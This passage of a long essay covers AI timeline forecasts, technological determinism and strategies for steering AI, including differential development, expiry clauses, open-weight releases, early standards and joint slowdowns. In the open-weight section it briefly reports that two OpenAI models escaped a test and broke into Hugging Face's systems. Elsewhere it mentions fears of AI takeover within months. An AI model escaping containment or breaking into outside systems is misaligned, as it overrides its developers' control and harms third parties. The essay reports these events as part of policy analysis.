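Forecasters often turn such a trend into a date by choosing a horizon that would matter and counting the doublings needed to reach it. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours. That is 74 times as long as 27 hours, so getting there from 27 hours takes 6.2 doublings. The table shows when models would reach that horizon, counting from November 2026.

| Doubling time | Months needed | Date |
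|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 22 | Autumn 2028 |
| 4 months | 25 | End of 2028 |
| 5 months | 31 | Mid-2029 |
| 7 months | 43 | Mid-2030 |

Each extra month of doubling time delays the date the target is reached by about six months, and the delay is longer for more distant targets. A mistake about today's level matters less, because it moves the date by the same amount however distant the target is.

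Some weaknesses in METR's data seem to matter little. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3, which moves the dates in the table by about four months at the fastest rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, the recorded times understate how hard those tasks are, and the true growth is faster. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

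A more basic problem is that doublings may not all be equally difficult. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models, but outside that range difficulty rose almost steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but it can't explain the growth since March 2025, when the best model was already past the 2-to-30-minute range.

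The measure may stop being meaningful for tasks longer than a few weeks. Cotra points out that hardly any single task takes a year, and that most year-long software projects are collections of shorter tasks that several people can do at once. If AI agents could divide up the work and keep good enough records, a horizon of about 80 hours might be enough for very large projects, and the dates in the table would be too late. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because someone still has to understand how the parts fit together.

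### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far exceeds human ability. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo had by then already moved his median forecast (the date an event is as likely to come before as after) from 2027 to 2028. The group kept 2027 because he still considered it the single most likely year.

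Eli Lifland, another author, expected AI to match top experts at nearly all mental work by 2031. After corrections to the group's model, Lifland moved that date to 2033 in July 2025 and to 2035 that November.

But the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI ones went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. With ten doublings to go, Kokotajlo's cut brings the date forward by 15 months. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him so much that he lowered the horizon he thought such an AI would need from three years to one, which brings the date forward by another six months at four months per doubling.

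In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident because they had better methods and evidence. Less than three months later they made their largest revision. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The newer update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

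In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, their most aggressive model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

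If METR's estimate is right, a large revision was justified. But outsiders can hardly check the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues support their new dates with simple extrapolations, which give results between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they used separate evidence. Lifland and colleagues' full model gave February 2027 when fitted to METR's estimate alone, but a later date when they added an estimate of the speed-up in May.

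The AI 2027 scenario has held up better than many people expected, though progress has been slower than it predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared its figures for 2025 with what happened and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. They later raised this to about 75%. On the new estimate, however, AI's contribution to AI research is five months ahead of the scenario. Progress can be behind on most measures and ahead on one, so a forecaster's dates depend heavily on which measures they trust.

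### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Forecasts about the economy have more often been too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years. Ten years later, many hospitals are still short of radiologists. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported at least some effect of AI on their operating profit, and that this share had stopped growing.

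The evidence on jobs is less clear. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. Hinton's and Altman's predictions are also a poor sample because they are famous and, unlike the questions the institute chose in 2022, were not selected in advance.

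AI companies' own records suggest that benchmark trends overstate what models can do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizon was 26.7 hours at the start of September. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which works out to about 12 minutes.

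The gap is smaller at a 50% success rate. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Both comparisons show that models are much less dependable on real work than on METR's tasks, but the size of the difference depends greatly on the success rate required. The share of tasks that OpenAI's agents completed had also doubled since March, so models are improving at real work too. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, because it has published little, whereas the AI Futures Project bases its new dates largely on Anthropic. Both could be right if Anthropic is far ahead, an objection Naam discusses.

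Models do worst where nobody can quickly check the answer. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of METR's new tests. In one, models designed new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Reinforcement learning needs a score, which is easy to supply for a program that either runs or fails but hard to supply for a choice of research direction.

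Epoch AI found a similar weakness in October 2026. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. The forecasts for 2027 depend on models soon becoming good at this kind of work, so these results are the best reason to doubt those forecasts. However, the results cover only a few tasks, and AI can speed up research by programming long before it can produce good research ideas.

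Anthropic has predicted that powerful AI, roughly equal to the best human experts, will exist by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, put the chance of this at about 6%.

### Why totals are easier to predict than particulars

Total scores are easier to predict than results on single tasks, partly for a statistical reason. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each of 228 tasks, independently of the others. About two times in three, its total score will be within three percentage points of 60%, although the result on any single task is hardly easier to predict than a coin toss. Real tasks are related, however, so one new training method can improve many scores at once, which is roughly what happened with Minerva and MATH. This is why a measure built from many kinds of task is usually smoother than a single benchmark.

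Progress in a technology is also steadier than progress in any one method, because only one method has to work. The essay *Technology Forecasting* criticises people who find a flaw in one approach and conclude that the goal cannot be achieved. If five independent approaches each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%, even though each will probably fail. Vacuum tubes could not keep shrinking, but transistors replaced them and computers kept improving. The argument is weaker when the approaches share an obstacle, such as a shortage of data or electricity, because they may all fail together.

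The scaling laws behind the data-centre build-out likewise predict a model's average error far better than its specific skills. Even OpenAI's staff did not foresee how many people would use ChatGPT. People copy one another, as in the music experiments, so small differences in timing or attention can decide which product they adopt. Averaging over many tasks does not remove this uncertainty, because there is only one market.

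Institutions' reactions are even harder to forecast, because a few people often decide them. Google kept its chatbot private for about two years and then announced a public one within weeks. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises two scenarios of people gradually losing control to AI for including feedback loops that worsen the danger but none that would check it. In both, society slides towards disaster without serious resistance. Past conflicts over technology make this lack of resistance implausible, though they don't show when resistance would come or whether it would succeed.

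### Do forecasts change what happens?

AI forecasts may affect AI's progress, because investors, researchers and officials read them. Jedlička compares this to a bank run. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound before.

A forecast can influence AI development and still be wrong, because it can attract investment, but belief alone doesn't produce chip factories. Suppose that AI able to do all research would otherwise arrive in 2032, and that each year by which a widely believed forecast precedes that date attracts enough extra investment to bring the arrival forward by 0.3 years. A forecast of 2027 would then lead to AI arriving in mid-2030, 18 months sooner than it otherwise would have but still more than three years later than predicted.

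There is good evidence that expectations in general speed up AI. Chipmakers used Moore's law as a timetable, companies sign computing contracts because they expect growth, and OpenAI released ChatGPT early because it feared a rival's launch. It is much harder to show that a published scenario such as *AI 2027* changed anyone's spending, since companies had strong commercial reasons to invest anyway. But Anthropic believes that information about the pace of research can affect competitors. It told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

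A forecast can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. Lifland and colleagues published their new dates quickly because they want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a risk of AI taking over within 6 to 12 months and also wants a pause. If governments or companies agreed to a pause, the early dates would probably pass without the predicted event, and the warning would look mistaken to anyone who forgot that it assumed no deliberate slowdown.

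That condition makes a forecast fairer but also harder to test, because after a pause nobody could observe what would have happened without one. Near-term predictions reduce this problem. *AI 2027* included figures for 2025, so its authors could compare its predicted pace with actual progress before the main events were due and before many readers could act on the forecast.

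## What the cases share, and whether AI's course was fixed in advance

The table compares the seven cases. Its last column names whoever could most easily have changed the outcome.

| Case | What set it off | What fed back | What surprised people | What is still reversible | Who could have changed it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hardware | Cheap parallel chips for video games | Researchers chose methods that suited the chips, and chipmakers designed for those methods | Gamers' chips revived neural networks | Network designs, within a few years; reliance on matrix multiplication, only slowly | Research funders and chipmakers, mainly before 2013 |
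| ChatGPT and the race | OpenAI's fear that a rival would launch first | Each release made other companies expect a race | The size of the public response | The pace of releases, if companies slow down together | OpenAI, in November 2022 and again before GPT-4 |
| Data centres | Scaling laws and fast-growing revenue | Revenue and expected growth paid for more computing | Little so far; nobody knows whether the spending will pay | Unbuilt projects, and chips as they age; not the debt | Companies, investors and governments, before each contract |
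| Assistant character | Two researchers' fourteen invented conversations | Later models learned from text by and about earlier ones | Stories about hostile AI may have influenced real models | Most of it, with new examples late in training | Any developer, in each new model |
| Goblin habit | A reward for playful language | Rewarded answers became training examples | The habit spread beyond one personality | Nearly all of it, in the next model | OpenAI, from November 2025 |
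| OpenClaw | A hobby project and a forum post | Attention brought users, and users brought add-ons | A one-hour prototype became hugely popular | Users' choice of agent, but not the release of the code | Steinberger, before late January 2026 |
| AI forecasts | Trends in test scores | Forecasts may encourage investment or caution | Mathematics came early and economic effects late | The forecasts themselves | Forecasters, at every update |

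Lock-in is strongest for hardware and data centres. A researcher whose idea runs badly on GPUs can't get a new kind of chip made alone, and Anthropic would still owe its suppliers money if it stopped growing. Each company was also locked into the race that followed ChatGPT, but only by its rivals' behaviour, since it would have lost customers if it slowed down alone. An agreement among the companies could end the race quickly, but they would still owe money on their data centres.

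OpenClaw was mainly a surprise. Attention helped it grow, but users could leave with their files, and many did. The errors in AI forecasts were only surprises, because underestimating a model's mathematics score did not make later progress harder to steer. OpenAI could largely correct the goblin habit because it controlled every part of the loop.

A development seems harder to reverse when more parties would have to act together, and how much it surprised people seems to matter less. One company could deal with the goblins, and each developer can revise its own assistant. Slowing the race would require several companies to act, and moving AI away from matrix multiplication would require most of the industry.

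In several cases, change was easiest before anyone had a reason to want it. Steinberger could have chosen safer default settings in December 2025, when almost nobody used his program. OpenAI could have looked for the cause of the goblin habit in November 2025, when it seemed harmless. Data centres are an exception, because central banks and researchers are already warning about the risks while much of the construction is still to come.

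These cases can't show how often small events grow so large. OpenClaw is on the list because it succeeded, unlike Steinberger's many earlier projects. The cases also include no good example of a process beyond all control, because nobody with the power to change a whole outcome tried to change it and failed. Anthropic held back Claude in 2022 and the race began anyway, but Anthropic had no power over its rivals.

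### The argument that AI's course was inevitable

Technological determinism offers another explanation of why nobody stopped these developments. Jedlička distinguishes a strong form, in which technology follows its own logic and determines how society changes, from a weak form, in which society also influences technology but technical momentum has more influence.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, writing for the automation company Mechanize, come close to the strong form in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). They think physical limits and economic incentives have already settled the course of civilisation, at least roughly. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the stream but can't stop it from reaching the valley floor.

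Barnett and colleagues begin with inventions that several people made at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues treat GPT-4, which appeared about two years after the computing power it needed became available, as a recent case.

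Their next piece of evidence comes from isolated societies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years. Yet both societies had irrigated farms, rectangular street grids, money, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that bans fail when a technology has no good substitute. Governments could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job, but nuclear weapons spread despite efforts to stop them. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American controls on encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. They explain the apparent exception of human cloning by arguing that it would take decades to give anyone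 an advantage.

AI, by contrast, would give a large advantage soon, so they expect any country that refuses it to fall behind. They also expect systems that replace workers to beat tools that assist them, because a vacuum cleaner still needs a person in the room, while robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. In their view, the only choice left is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to do it. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize. The company's staff have a business reason to want this conclusion, though that doesn't make their evidence wrong.

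### How often people invent the same thing twice

Some combinations are obvious once the parts exist. Kelly (2010) quotes an early catalogue of inventions that lists six men who each claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway. The catalogue suggests that the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. OpenClaw fits this pattern, since it combined parts that programmers already had, and other people had built similar agents.

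Famous examples of simultaneous invention don't show how often it happens. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, compares several attempts to measure the rate. In structural biology, scientists deposit their results in a shared database before publication, so researchers can see when teams have worked on the same protein without knowing it. This happened for 2.9% of proteins. A 1966 survey of scientists implies a similar figure, about 2.5% of research projects. For American patents, the share is only about 0.02%.

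At such rates, an idea could easily go unpublished for decades. If the chance that somebody else publishes it is 3% a year, the chance that nobody does in 20 years is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. At 2% a year it is 67%. Important problems attract more people, which raises the annual chance, and at 10% a year the chance that nobody publishes the idea in 20 years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of human knowledge is secure, but that the branches and twigs could easily have grown elsewhere.

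Several people often worked independently on the same historically important invention. *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a history that lists 23 inventors of the light bulb before Thomas Edison. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter examined about 190 important inventions from 1800 to 1970. He found parallel efforts for 105, and more than one success or near-success for 72. Potter had to judge which efforts were independent, and he may have missed some efforts because rivals often stop once somebody succeeds.

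His list also contains only inventions that somebody made and historians remembered, so it can't include useful technologies that nobody ever thought of. The high rate of repeats is therefore good evidence that removing one inventor would seldom have mattered much, but much weaker evidence that every important technology gets invented.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 2022 OpenAI and four other companies each had a 20% chance per year of releasing a good public chatbot like ChatGPT, independently of one another. The chance of at least one release within two years would be 89%, or 83% without OpenAI. But the companies were not independent, because several held back for similar reasons and watched what the others did. If every company waits for another to go first, having five of them adds much less certainty than this calculation suggests.

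### Inventions that people lost or left unused

Drago answers the argument from isolated societies with cases in which people did not use or keep technology they had. Mesoamerican peoples put wheels on toys but not on carts. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals, but Drago replies that people can push wheelbarrows. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. The Greeks built a mechanical computer for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century AD.

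These examples defeat the claim that invention and use follow quickly whenever the conditions are right. They are weaker evidence against a claim about the very long run, because carts, good concrete and clockwork all came eventually. Drago objects that a theory can't be tested if its defenders can always say that more time is needed. He also notes that Barnett and colleagues first claim that technologies in general appear once the conditions allow, but later claim only that those with a decisive advantage are unstoppable. If people call an advantage decisive only after a technology has spread, no counterexample can exist.

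This is a fair criticism of the essay, though Barnett and colleagues could repair the thesis by saying in advance which technologies will prove irresistible, and by when. Human cloning shows why that matters. Karpf, in *The myth of technological inevitability*, recalls a magazine cover from March 1998 that showed a fictional cloned child, born in 1999. Human cloning has still not arrived. Barnett and colleagues may be right that its benefits would come too slowly for it to be a fair test, but they offer this explanation only after cloning has failed to arrive.

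Scientists cut off from one another provide a more careful test than the Aztecs, for whom Barnett and colleagues mostly list similarities. Clancy reports that during the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the titles of papers from the two sides grew less alike every year until the war ended. American and Soviet mathematicians also developed different specialities during the Cold War. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on similar problems. Even so, the sudden arrival of Soviet ideas does not seem to have transformed American mathematics, which suggests that the most important results had already reached America or been discovered there independently.

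AI companies have never been isolated like this. Google published the transformer, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. These companies all built similar chatbots, but because they shared ideas and people, the similarity is poor evidence that only one good path existed.

### Small events and the power to cooperate

Another objection to inevitability is that single decisions can redirect history. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, an officer in the air defence forces, correctly judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. If he had followed the rules, a nuclear war might have set technology back by generations.

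So history is not completely fixed, but small differences need something to amplify them before they lead to a different set of technologies. In Arthur's model, if earlier adoptions don't make a technology more attractive, the two technologies end up with almost equal shares after 10,000 adopters arrive at random. The objection therefore applies only to the parts of AI where early leads grow, such as the race after ChatGPT.

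A stronger reply is that people, unlike a stream, can make agreements and may get better at keeping them. The world has fewer nuclear weapons than at the height of the Cold War, and no country has used one in war since 1945. China kept the secret of silk production from spreading west for centuries, although foreigners had strong reasons to want it. Barnett and colleagues treat humanity's present difficulty in cooperating as if it were a law of nature. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two AI companies, racing and developing at a safe pace are both stable outcomes over a range of danger levels, so incentives alone don't determine which one happens.

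The nuclear example is limited, though, because agreements reduced the number of weapons after several countries had built them. That is better evidence that people can govern a dangerous technology than that they can do without it. Current proposals for AI mostly aim only to govern the technology. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) introduce an interview about how the United States and China might agree to slow AI down. Even under that plan, only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. The plan's supporters disagree with Mechanize much more about the speed and conditions of AI development than about where it is heading.

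Barnett and colleagues themselves accept that societies may be able to delay or regulate a technology. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts a good deal of determinism but still thinks this concession is very important. Britain was too small to keep its empire, so its large colonies were all going to become independent. But Canada and Australia separated from it slowly and peacefully, while millions of people were displaced and hundreds of thousands were killed when India became independent. Knowing that the colonies would become independent was not enough to predict how violent the process would be or what condition the countries would be in afterward.

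### How competition can impose a technology nobody wants

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has a more careful explanation of why technologies spread, which he set out in academic work in 2015 and explained to 80,000 Hours in 2025. He argues that military and economic competition forces people to adopt them. If one group gains an advantage from a technology, other groups have to adopt it or lose resources to that group. This can happen even when all of them would have preferred to live without it. Dafoe offers this as a reply to critics of determinism, who often say that technology only opens a door and that people decide whether to walk through it.

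Dafoe's main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, the government gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. By his account, Japan then lost the technology and lived without it for about 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. Japan had a revolution within 15 years and began learning all it could from Western industry. Its isolation by sea had let it live differently, but only while stronger countries left it alone.

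Google's experience with chatbots was similar on a small scale. It could keep its chatbot private while no rival had a popular one, but it lost that freedom within weeks of ChatGPT's success. Dafoe's theory explains this better than the stream analogy does, because it includes the conditions that let a group hold out for a time, such as distance, wealth or a lack of rivals.

Competition selects only for what helps a group win. It favours chatbots that work over those that don't, but hardly affects the choice between two that work equally well. It can explain why AI assistants are useful and usually polite, but not why one of them talked about goblins. Laws and agreements can also change what it takes to win.

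Dafoe suspects that many claims of path dependence are exaggerated, because one route was often cheaper or better from the start. His examples are claims that electric cars or wind and solar power could have succeeded much earlier with more investment. He also thinks companies would have done some safety research anyway, because their products depend on it. People worried about safety developed training on human feedback, but companies needed some such method to make their assistants usable. He suggests that without safety research, the method might have come two years later.

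He also points out that scholars who study decisions up close tend to explain events by people's choices, while those who study centuries tend to explain them by technology. The seven AI cases all cover short periods in detail, so they probably make AI's course look more open than it will to a historian who sees only the broad outline.

### What was likely to happen anyway

In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy argues that policy can probably change the timing, order and details of technologies a great deal, but that major paradigms tend to turn up eventually. There is room for choice because components can be combined in so many ways. A hundred components can form 161,700 groups of three, so inventors try only a few, and whatever gets an early lead tends to keep it. But inventors may still converge on the same technologies, because useful combinations may be rare, many routes can lead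 to the same facts about nature, and inventors, unlike evolution, can look ahead.

By this standard, large neural networks were probably coming. Dafoe notes that the main ideas existed long before computing was cheap enough to use them, and that any doctoral student could try them once it became so. This fits AlexNet, which ran on chips made for gamers, much better than it fits GPT-4. Only a few organisations could afford a model like GPT-4, so their decisions had more influence on when it appeared. Some doubt about neural networks remains, because nobody has given the older methods comparable effort and suitable chips.

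A popular chatbot was also very likely to appear by the end of 2022, as was a popular personal agent by early 2026. Once companies believed that more computing reliably improved their models, heavy spending on data centres was hard to avoid, though how much they spent and borrowed depended on how much growth they expected. The transformer's long dominance looks less inevitable, because a recurrent design has since beaten it in a small but fair test. The month of ChatGPT's launch, the finer traits of the assistant character and OpenClaw's open default settings could all easily have been different.

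Almost any event looks more inevitable when it is described more broadly. Some company was going to release a successful chatbot, but it was far from certain that OpenAI would do so before GPT-4 was ready, just when Google had decided to wait. People who argue over whether that launch was inevitable may have different descriptions of it in mind. The details that a broad description leaves out can still be important. OpenClaw's default settings, for example, exposed many users' computers to attack.

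Full automation is the hardest outcome to classify as fixed in advance or not. Barnett and colleagues think it was fixed. Drago, whose company builds AI meant to keep people competitive, thinks it depends partly on which kind of AI comes first. Workers can pay for tools that help them only while they still earn wages, so early automation would shrink the market for those tools. Dafoe's theory implies that the more productive approach will spread, but nobody knows how long a person with AI will do better than AI alone. The answer probably differs between jobs, and laws will also affect which approach spreads. Keller expects the American Medical Association to fight hard to keep work in doctors' hands, and where it succeeds, the cheaper system may not be adopted.

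## What this means for steering AI toward safer outcomes

The goblin habit and OpenClaw's default settings are examples of the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, society has adapted to the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

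AI may leave little time between the two stages. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He notes that in four years, AI models went from barely being able to write a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

### The dilemma in Arthur's model

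In the worked example of Arthur's model, ten extra adopters at the start raise a technology's chance of winning from 50% to 31/42, or about 74%. If the technology is already trailing by 40, the same ten only cut its rival's lead to 30, and every newcomer still picks the leader because the lead is above 20. The trailing technology would need 20 extra adopters to have any chance of winning, and that chance would be 1 in 42.

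This accounts for how change gets harder over time, but not for how little is known early on. Suppose that one technology is more dangerous than the other, and that a planner with ten adopters to place has to guess which. If the guess is right 60% of the time, acting at the start raises the safer technology's chance of winning by only about 5 percentage points on average, because the planner often helps the wrong one. If the planner waits for 100 adoptions and is then right 90% of the time, the average gain is about 17 points, even allowing for the 7% chance that the contest is already over. Waiting to learn more can therefore be better, but outside a model nobody knows how close the point of no return is.

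Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they could correct later, because he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. Preferring correctable decisions is one of four strategies people now propose for AI. The others are speeding up protective technologies, setting defaults early and slowing down together.

### Speeding up protective technologies

Differential technology development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones instead of trying to stop progress. Drago takes renewable energy as his model. For a long time, wind and solar power cost more than fossil fuels. Governments and investors funded them before they could compete, without first banning coal, and both now match fossil fuels on cost. In Arthur's terms, the subsidies supported a slow starter while most customers would have chosen its rival. It is uncertain how much time the subsidies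 saved, since Dafoe doubts that renewables could have succeeded much earlier. Drago also points out that many decades separated industrialisation from dangerous climate change. That left time to develop a substitute, but AI may not allow as much.

The best argument for this strategy is that one company or government can pursue it alone. *AI tools for existential security*, from Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI, contrasts this with delaying dangerous abilities, which may need general agreement. For example, a developer can build the software around a protective tool and find users for it before AI models are good enough to run it, so that people adopt the tool as soon as the models are ready.

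In *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* (Forethought, January 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill turns the idea into a policy. He would restrict training above a computing threshold only if it aimed at AI that can automate AI research or chip design, or that could help produce something like an engineered pathogen. Most plans for an international AI project would give it control of all training above such a threshold. He worries most about automated research because it could speed up progress so much that many other problems arrive at once. Governments would also offer grants, prizes and advance orders for AI that helps people forecast events, analyse policies or find deals that benefit both sides. He thinks companies would resist this approach less than a general ban, and that a country may gain when its rival has AI that is good at finding such deals.

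The main objection is that protective and dangerous abilities are hard to separate. MacAskill concedes that somebody might retrain a permitted model to do forbidden things. He compares his rule to the law on financial fraud, which works even though no statute lists every kind. But ordinary programming is a large part of AI research, whereas honest banking doesn't require fraud. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June 2026. A rule against AI that meaningfully automates AI research might now apply to products already on sale.

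Controlling who first gets access to an AI ability is easier than separating good abilities from bad ones. The ability to find weaknesses in software, for example, helps both attackers and defenders. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders first.

### Keeping options open

A decision with an expiry date is easier to correct than a permanent one. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) gives the example of Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements. After five years they started to negotiate permanent ones, which came into force four years later. Because the first terms were temporary, countries other than the United States found it easier to join. MacAskill suggests expiry clauses for major AI laws and institutions, particularly on questions nobody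 can yet answer, such as what rights AI systems should have. He adds that, because AI may change a great deal in a few years, a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of on a set date.

An expiry date helps only if people can still choose differently when it arrives. Under increasing returns, a temporary standard may have gained so many users by then that leaving it is no longer practical. Expiry dates can also end good protections, because a company that dislikes a safety rule only has to block its renewal.

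### Open-weight releases

Once a model's weights are published, its developer permanently loses the option of withdrawing them. In February 2023, Meta offered a family of language models called LLaMA to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but other copies kept circulating, and within weeks programmers had a version running on laptops. That July, Meta itself released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download. The leak was an accident, but free language models were coming anyway, since groups such as EleutherAI and BigScience had already published theirs.

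Many of the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Axios reports that some American companies and officials fear such models are closing the gap and putting advanced abilities beyond the control of any company or government.

There are good arguments for open release. Outsiders can study and retrain an open-weight model, and much of the evidence about how assistants acquire their character comes from models such as Olmo and Llama. Open release also limits the power of the few who control closed models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes one example, Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in 2026 to comply with American export controls. Nobody could have cut off users who had their own copies. Openness also has strong industry support. The newsletter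 The AI Daily Brief reported in July that nearly every major technology company had signed a letter asking the US government to protect open-source AI.

The argument against releasing a model's weights is that the developer can't withdraw the model if something goes wrong. That same month, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI deactivated the more capable model and restricted access to it, which it could do only because nobody else had the weights. Users of an open-weight model can also train away its safeguards, and the developer cannot repair their copies.

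Testing a model before release can be worth the delay. Suppose a release brings a benefit of 10 if the model is harmless and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 5%. Releasing it now is worth 4.5 on average. If six months of testing subtracts 1 but shows whether the model is dangerous, the developer can release it only if it is harmless, and waiting is worth 8.5 on average. But if a competitor is about to publish an equally capable model, waiting still loses 1 and prevents no harm. Caution therefore matters most for the first open-weight model with a dangerous ability, and much less for a model that only matches what people can already download.

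### Setting defaults and standards early

Rules can be easier to agree on early, when few people have anything to lose from them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 governs "the Moon and other celestial bodies", and the other bodies in the solar system contain vastly more resources than the Moon. MacAskill points out that it is still unclear which private uses of those resources the treaty forbids. Negotiators could have settled the question when no company could mine an asteroid. Now some companies hope to, and American policy is permissive. MacAskill suggests that new space laws should require international agreement before anyone claims resources beyond the solar system, and thinks such a clause would meet little opposition today.

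The treaty also shows the limits of this strategy, because its drafters would have had to foresee private space companies. A rule based on a wrong guess can be as hard to remove as a good one. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a further problem with AI standards. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers would struggle. Critics fear that rules meant to make AI safer will protect the largest companies from competition.

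Early standards make the most sense where changing course later would be hard, as with data centres or treaties. They matter less for an assistant's character, because developers can add better examples to the training data of each new model.

### Slowing down together

After ChatGPT's release, AI companies were in a race that none could leave on its own without losing customers. This is the main argument for a joint slowdown, and in 2026 the companies began to make it themselves.

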